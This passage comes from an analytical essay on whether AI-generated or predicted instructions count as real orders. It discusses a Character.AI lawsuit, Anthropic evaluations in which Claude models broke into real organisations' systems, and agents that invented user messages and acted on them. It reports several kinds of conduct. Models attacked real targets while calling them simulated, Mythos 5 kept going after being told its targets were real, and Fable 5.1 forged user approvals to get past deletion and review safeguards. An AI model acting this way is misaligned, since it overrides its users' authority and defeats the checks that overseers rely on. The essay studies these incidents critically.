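On the second view, these were pretended requests whatever the boy believed, while on the fourth they could become real if he took them as requests. The four tests don't fully support either answer. If he had talked to a girl at school, he might have felt that he had broken a promise, although he would have let no one down. No person had made the request, so no one could withdraw it, but somebody might still be held responsible for it. The court held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk.

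The court reached this conclusion without needing to identify a speaker. It treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, and not from the ideas or expressions in it. A company can therefore be responsible for a request as the maker of a faulty product, even if it did not make the request.

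The defendants also argued that the characters' output was speech, which the US constitution protects. The court replied that they had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that "at this stage" it was "not prepared to hold" that they are. It drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the Supreme Court, who had asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions about its content to a language model. Her question is close to the one in the third view about whether anyone is there, but the legal test for speech isn't a test for illocutionary acts.

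The case did not answer that question. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the companies had agreed "in principle" to settle several such lawsuits. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the case.

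### Real targets in a fictional exercise

In an exercise, a real person gives a real instruction about invented things. For example, an officer on a firing range orders a recruit to fire at cardboard targets that represent the enemy, and tells him that nobody is out there. If a farmer has wandered onto the range, the officer hasn't ordered anyone to shoot him, and a recruit who sees the farmer and holds his fire hasn't disobeyed.

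Something similar went wrong in tests of whether Claude models could break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes exercises in which a model in a fictional scenario had to find secret information on another machine. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access, and in some runs it broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three such incidents, in six runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

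The models' written reasoning treated the targets in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. Its reasoning called the company real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 briefly considered that it might be on the real internet, where what it was about to do would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation and went ahead.
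- An internal research model ran checks and concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet. Much later, its reasoning identified a real company as outside the exercise, and it stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but it nearly always treated the machines as part of the exercise.

The behaviour of Opus 4.7 shows that the table's two questions are too simple for an exercise. A boxer knows that her sparring partner is real, but she hits him because he has agreed to it. Whether an attack is part of an exercise therefore depends both on whether the target is real and on whether anyone has permission to attack it. When Anthropic paused the recorded run at various points and asked about this, Opus 4.7 answered 89 per cent of the time that the company was real and 75 per cent of the time that the model had authorisation. When then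 asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover them.

No one had ordered the models to attack these organisations. The prompts set no limits on where to search, and Anthropic wrote in July that the models had done what they were asked to do in the evaluation. But whoever wrote the prompts also told the models that there was no internet, so they can't have meant them to search anything on it. The instruction gave the models no more reason to break into a real company than the officer's order gave the recruit to shoot the farmer.

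Unlike a recruit on a firing range, who can shout to the officer if something moves, the models worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours, with no one to ask and no one to call the exercise off. The early version of Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times before the run was over. In a later experiment, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if something in the set-up had failed. With that permission, the model gave up within four turns every time its original target disappeared. As for who must answer for the instruction, Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

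The July post explained the incidents mainly by what the models believed. It said they had been misled about the internet and had therefore, "arguably reasonably", taken real systems for simulations. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic had shown each piece of evidence from the Mythos 5 run, on its own, to separate copies of the same model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly called the evidence real in about 1 per cent of its steps.

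The correction also affects the first question in the table. If a model describes a command as part of a simulation in its reasoning, this is some evidence that the model treats the command as simulated, but the description may also be an excuse for going on.

### Whether models act differently when they take a scenario to be real

*Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 study by Anthropic, was an early attempt to test whether models behave differently when they believe a situation is real. It placed models in fictional workplace scenarios and found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was real than when it stated that it was a test. This comparison left open whether the belief affected the behaviour, because the runs were grouped by the model's own statements.

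A model told that a situation is real may still treat it as a test, which weakens experiments that compare such models with others told that it is a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models gave a probability of between 15 and 55 per cent that they were being evaluated, even when the instructions presented the situation as real use by the public. Without any instructions, the probability was about as high or higher. It also rose by 13 to 27 per cent when the material was written in the style of AI researchers.

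Anthropic instead went back to the recorded incidents, changed what the model had in front of it, and let it continue from there. This was the result for Opus 4.7:

| What the researchers added | How often the model went on to act on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

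Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to the model's behavior, as one would expect if the model was already treating the company as real. A notice prohibiting the actions made a large difference, and nearly all the actions that remained after it only read information.

Mythos 5 should have been a better test of belief, since it repeatedly described everything as simulated in its reasoning. Adding evidence that the systems were real, just before it committed to its plan, raised the share of replays in which it wrote that they might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without that evidence. It stopped continuing by the same route only when told unambiguously that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22 per cent of replays.

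These results suggest that Mythos 5's talk of simulation was at least partly a justification for what it did, not the cause. Its answers to questions also support this. When it admitted that its actions might do real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. The research model's belief about whether its setting was simulated seems to have mattered more. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, the model stopped in every replay, and when the statement was that the internet was simulated, it never stopped. With no statement added, it stopped in 5.5 per cent of replays, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck.

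Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the text, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time. This fell to 55 per cent after one further turn of the model's own work, and to 40 per cent after three. The reminder was still in the text and nobody had withdrawn it. A person who has been given an order normally still has a reason to follow it after doing three other things. If a prohibition weakens this quickly, it affects the model less like an order and more like a sign noticed in passing. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

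Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all of these harmful runs, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake. It was right, so the experiment can't show what the models would do on the real internet. The rates are also probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

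The strongest evidence that believing in real victims isn't enough to stop a model comes from another test in July 2026, in which Mythos 5 targeted a real software project. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports the UK's AI Security Institute's finding that the model continued even after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people uninvolved in the exercise. It often acknowledged that it could harm them. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. This fits poorly with the earlier finding that an unambiguous statement stopped it. Such a statement, like the reminder about scope, may work mainly when it is recent, but the two tests differed in too many ways to be sure.

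Training may be part of the explanation. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so a model may lean towards concluding that it is in one when it is uncertain. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training runs, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website or program was fake, and in those cases it was. For such a model, a command that reaches a real machine may be the exception. An operator who wants it to leave a system alone should probably forbid access, and keep repeating the prohibition, rather than rely on evidence that the system is real.

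## When a model predicts its user's order and obeys it

A model that can continue a ship's log with the captain's next order can also continue a chat with the user's next order. If the chat is with an agent that runs tools, the agent may then carry out that order. Several users of programming agents have reported this since January 2026. Their individual reports don't show how often it happens, and they probably overrepresent alarming cases, since few people would notice if a model invented a harmless user message such as "thanks".

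### The reports

*The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) gives the clearest case. Dwyer, a programmer, had told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, how to publish a few websites, and for months had let it run commands without asking permission. In January he asked it to preview an article he was writing and list the five worst errors. It listed five real ones, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the errors. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then corrected the errors and published again, so the damage was small.

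In his second case, Claude had failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to try again. It then answered its own question in Dwyer's voice, calling off the work with "That's enough, thanks!" and promising that he would check the missing routes himself.

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, April 2026) collects similar reports from others. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an expensive chip for running AI models) and then claimed the user had given this instruction. In another, Claude asked whether to commit its progress (record the changes in the project's history) and went on as if the user had approved.

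The same month, Young reported in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* that when he and a colleague left Claude Code alone to monitor training runs, it sometimes wrote a message beginning with "Human:" between checks and acted on it. Some of these messages were instructions to monitor the runs differently, which it followed. They saw this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A commenter on Young's post described a case from late March. Claude had asked whether to commit some work and update a file of notes. After a notice that a background task had finished, Claude wrote, "Yes, please commit", followed by an instruction about which setting to use in future. Claude had started to read a file when the user interrupted to say he hadn't typed that. Claude replied that the message had appeared to come from him but wasn't his, and that it would disregard it.

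In May, a user of Cursor, another programming tool, described a case in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*. An agent running on Opus 4.7 offered options A, B and C. The message "I choose B" then appeared in Chinese, with a date, a time and the tags that Cursor puts around real messages. The user hadn't sent it, but the agent responded as if he had.

### How a model can come to answer itself

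Nobody has published a full technical record of Dwyer's case, but something like this probably happened:

1. The model listed the typos. In conversations of this kind, the user usually speaks next and says what to do about them.
2. Normally the model would have produced the marker that ends its turn, and the harness would have stopped sampling and waited for Dwyer. This time, either the marker didn't come or the harness ran the model again without waiting.
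3. The model continued with a reply that a user might give, and the program added it to the text.
4. The model computed its next tokens from the whole text, which now contained "Please deploy." An assistant that has just received this instruction usually carries it out, so a call to the deployment tool became very likely.
5. The harness ran the call. Dwyer had turned off the permission checks, so no one saw it first.

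The third step needs no special ability, since post-training makes a model less likely to write the user's side of a conversation but doesn't necessarily prevent it. The invented message also needn't contain a real turn marker. If the model spells out "Human:" in ordinary text, a harness that checks only for the marker won't stop the generation.

The fourth step is how sampling always works. This is harmless in a ship's log, because there is no actual captain to object, but in a chat only the user is entitled to decide what he says next.

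Long unattended runs give the model many opportunities to make this mistake. Suppose an agent checks a training run every five minutes, and at each check there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it writes its user's reply. It makes 288 checks a day, so the chance of at least one invented reply is 1 − 0.999²⁸⁸, or about 25 per cent a day. Someone who exchanges ten messages a day with the same agent would have about a 1 per cent chance. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

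### Is the harness or the model at fault?

Dwyer first blamed the harness. He thought it was labelling the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user, which would explain why the model so confidently attributed them to him. Harnesses do put a lot of other text under the user's label. In *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026), a developer examined 17,305 entries with that label from 88 of his Claude Code sessions. By his count, 86.7 per cent were tool call results or text that Claude Code had inserted, not anything a person had plausibly typed.

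Wrong labels could explain why the model attributed "Please deploy" to Dwyer, but not why a model that had just found five real errors then wrote that they were intentional. That remark makes sense coming from the article's author, but not as part of the model's reasoning about its own list. Dwyer became less sure of his explanation after readers reported similar problems with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. Several had noticed the problem in conversations nearing the limit of how much text the model could process.

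Cursor's staff found that their program sometimes added a message telling the model to continue after the model had already finished. They also found that the model repeated the tags that mark a user's message, and that the program failed to neutralise them. They later said that the first problem had become much less common, but that they were still tracking the second.

Anthropic has said little about this problem. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, reports that in April the company blamed two months of complaints about Claude Code on three faults in the harness, not on the models. The fault Willison singles out made Claude forgetful and repetitive, which is a different problem.

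The release notes for Claude Code are more relevant. In June, Anthropic fixed a fault that made the harness treat scheduled tasks and automatic messages from other services as keyboard input, which had allowed them to approve pending actions. These inputs were real but mislabelled. In July, Anthropic changed the notices about background tasks to state that no human input had occurred, "preventing fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on". This is probably the closest it has come to a public account of the problem. The change is to the harness, but it would be pointless unless the model was liable to act as though a person had spoken. It also fits the case from Young's commenter, in which the invented "Yes" came directly after such a notice.

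Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports a score for "input hallucination", which means inventing or misrepresenting files, tool outputs or past user turns. In about 4,100 simulated sessions scored by another model, Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than earlier models. The score combines all three, so it doesn't show how often the model invents user turns.

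The same document describes a case from Anthropic's own use of Fable 5.1. The model's task was to count consecutive alerts that no human had responded to. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Anthropic says erratic behaviour of this general kind occurred in less than 0.001 per cent of the outputs it monitored.

The evidence fits a fault shared by the model and the harness better than a fault in either one alone. The model writes the user's reply, and the harness lets it do so and then runs the tool call that follows.

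### Can a model tell which messages are its own?

A model that could always recognize its own messages might have identified "Please deploy" as one of them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested for this ability in 25 models that anyone can download and inspect. They wrote 150 short, neutral texts and placed each one, unchanged, in an assistant turn, a user turn and a system turn, so only the turn's label and formatting differed.

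They then measured how far apart the three versions were in the network's internal activity. For the assistant's version, the measure is:

R = d(user, system) / average of d(assistant, user) and d(assistant, system)

Here d is the distance between two versions of the text. If the user and system versions are 2 apart and each is 10 from the assistant version, R is 0.2, and the assistant's message clearly stands out. If all three are equally far apart, R is 1. Li and colleagues say a model has a *self-index* if its own message reliably stands out this way in the later parts of the network. Thirteen of the 25 models had one.

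Each model was also asked who had written the message. Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 when the message was in its own turn, and at most 0.07 when it was elsewhere. Only seven models could recognise their own messages, and all seven were among the thirteen with a self-index. If the two abilities were unrelated, the chance of this would be 0.004.

To find out whether the self-index causes the recognition, Li and colleagues edited it. At each layer, they found the eight directions in which a model's own message differed most from the same text in a user turn. They then replaced the message's values along those directions with the values from the user turn. In all seven set-ups, which used six models, the rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less. The opposite edit made models claim the user's messages as their own more often, though only slightly so in some set-ups. The edited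 models still answered at least 93 per cent of unrelated questions correctly, so the edits hadn't simply damaged them.

The most important result for agents came from a guessing game. In an earlier message, the writer claimed to have chosen a secret number. The model should say "Go ahead" if it wrote that message and guess the number if the user did. In the set-ups where unedited models could play the game, editing the self-index changed which part they played, as the researchers predicted. Nobody had asked the models who wrote the message, so the self-index affects what a model does as well as what it says about authorship.

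That 18 of the 25 models couldn't recognise their own messages makes it less surprising that an agent would confuse its words with its user's. But the experiment counted the label as the correct answer. The researchers wrote the texts, so a model that identified one as its own relied on the label, not on a memory of writing it. If Claude Code stored "Please deploy" under Dwyer's label, even a model with a perfect self-index would attribute the message to him, but if the words stayed in the assistant's turn, a weak self-index could be to blame. The reply Dwyer received fits both explanations, and the study included no Claude models.

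The self-index can also depend on small details of the harness. Qwen3.8-27B's format normally adds an empty space for reasoning to each assistant message. When the researchers left out this space and the model answered without reasoning, the probability it gave to "you" for its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

### Users that models play on purpose

Researchers often deliberately have a model write a user's messages, to test an assistant without employing people. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models for this on about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, reversing the usual training so that the models learned to produce the user's side. Starting from a base model worked better than starting from an assistant, and they conclude that a base model can be trained towards either the user's role or the assistant's.

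They also found that assistants instructed to play users were too cooperative. When GPT-4o worked on coding and maths problems with a more realistic simulated user, its success rate fell from 74.6 to 57.4 per cent. An assistant that writes its own user's reply may well make that user too agreeable, in which case "Yes, please commit" is poor evidence of what the real user would have said.

*ToolTurns* (2026) uses much the same sequence as Dwyer's flight search, but by design. The agent asks its user a question, a model writes the reply, and the agent carries on. The model may make up details such as a budget or a location. There is no real user, so the model's reply doesn't replace anyone's answer.

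The agent in such a test may not know this. In *PersonaForge* (2026), the simulator has a hidden description of the user and the task, while the agent sees only the user's messages and its tool results. The testers know that the user is invented, but the agent has to respond as if he were real. The testers do want the agent to attempt the task, so, like the officer on the firing range, they are giving a real instruction about invented things. The simulated user's order therefore has a real person's instruction behind it, whereas nobody had asked Claude to speak for Dwyer.

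### The deploy case on the four views

The first view, that the model only predicts an order, fits this case better than the captain's. Dwyer was a real person about to reply, and his reply would have shown whether the prediction was right, whereas the captain's log had no true continuation to check the line against. The prediction was presumably wrong, since Dwyer had asked for a list of errors and was alarmed when the article went out with the errors in it.

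Suppose a waiter guesses that a regular customer will have the fish and tells the kitchen before the customer has spoken. The kitchen now has an order from the waiter, but the customer hasn't ordered anything, even if he wanted the fish. In Dwyer's case, the tool call is like the waiter's message to the kitchen. It ran because Dwyer had given the agent access to his websites, though he hadn't asked it to publish this article.

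The second view, that the order is pretended, doesn't fit. Neither side treated the exchange as fiction, so the exchange belongs in the last row of the four-cell table. The model may have slipped from the assistant's role into the user's, as an actor might speak a colleague's line by mistake, but unlike the actor's mistake, this one led to something being published.

On the third view, no one gave an order. In Goffman's terms, the model chose and produced the words, but the message presented Dwyer as the principal, the person whose position the words expressed, and he held no such position. This view seems right, but it doesn't explain why the message had an effect. It had one because the system is designed to act on text that looks like a user's instruction.

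The case is hardest for the fourth view. On the simplest version of that view, "Please deploy" was an order because the agent took it as one and acted on it. But the same model also wrote the message. If its uptake is enough, an agent can get any permission it lacks by writing it down, and a rule that requires the user's approval is worthless. A defender could count uptake only if it would continue after the receiver learned where the words came from. The uptake in the March case would fail this test, because the model dropped the instruction once the user said he hadn't typed the message.

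### Forged, mistaken or void

A forger makes something to pass it off as someone else's. Dwyer's report doesn't show that the model was trying to do this, and in the flight search its invented reply only ended the work early. A commenter on Young's post worried about where the habit might lead, because a model that invents a user's permission to skip a test no longer has to choose between obeying and cheating.

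Some of the instances in Anthropic's system card are closer to forgery. In one, a deletion needed the user's approval, and Fable 5.1 got past the check by supplying a quotation the user had never written. In another, a second agent refused to post a review without direct orders from the user, who had told Fable 5.1 to "post". Fable 5.1 then tried to start a new agent with a message falsely presented as written by the user, and a safeguard blocked it. Anthropic found behaviour of this kind in less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. In both instances, the model invented exactly the words it needed to get past the obstacle. This doesn't settle the third view's question of whether the model meant to deceive anyone, but "forged" describes these words much better than it describes "Please deploy."

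"Mistaken" describes what the agent did better than it describes the order. An officer who reads the wrong name from a list and sends Cadet Brown on guard duty has given a mistaken order, and Brown has to go until the officer corrects it. Dwyer gave no order that he could correct, and the agent's mistake was to treat the words as his.

"Void" describes the supposed order best. The words needed Dwyer's authority to count as an order, and he hadn't used it. If the agent had ignored them, it wouldn't have disobeyed him. The order can be void even though the model may not have attempted anything. Someone might doubt this because Austin's misfires are failed attempts, such as the passer-by's attempt to name a ship. But an unsigned cheque is void whether or not anyone was trying to pay with it, and it stays void even if a careless bank pays out.

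Suppose Dwyer had looked at the published article and written, "Fine, leave it up." He would have accepted that the agent took the words as an order, but McDonald's collaboration theory still wouldn't make the order his. Her theory requires the *speaker* to accept, and Dwyer wasn't the speaker, unlike the captain whose mate misheard him, who had said "open the forward valve".

Dwyer's acceptance would still have been a new instruction, to leave the article where it was, and he would have had to answer for it from then on. Similarly, an employer has to pay for paper he keeps, even if a clerk bought it in his name without asking or being told to. But acceptance can't change what the agent had reason to do at the time. If the agent had waited for an answer instead of deploying, Dwyer couldn't have complained later that it had disobeyed him.

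The case would be different if the user had told the agent beforehand, "If I don't answer within ten minutes, do whatever you think I'd say." The agent would then be following a real order by predicting his reply and acting on it, although he still wouldn't have written "Please deploy." Young mentions no such instruction to his agent, and nobody was reading while it changed how it monitored the runs. A user who hasn't seen a message doesn't accept it by staying silent. Once he has seen it, he should say that he didn't write it, as the user in March did, because otherwise the agent will keep working from a conversation in which he appears to have given the order.
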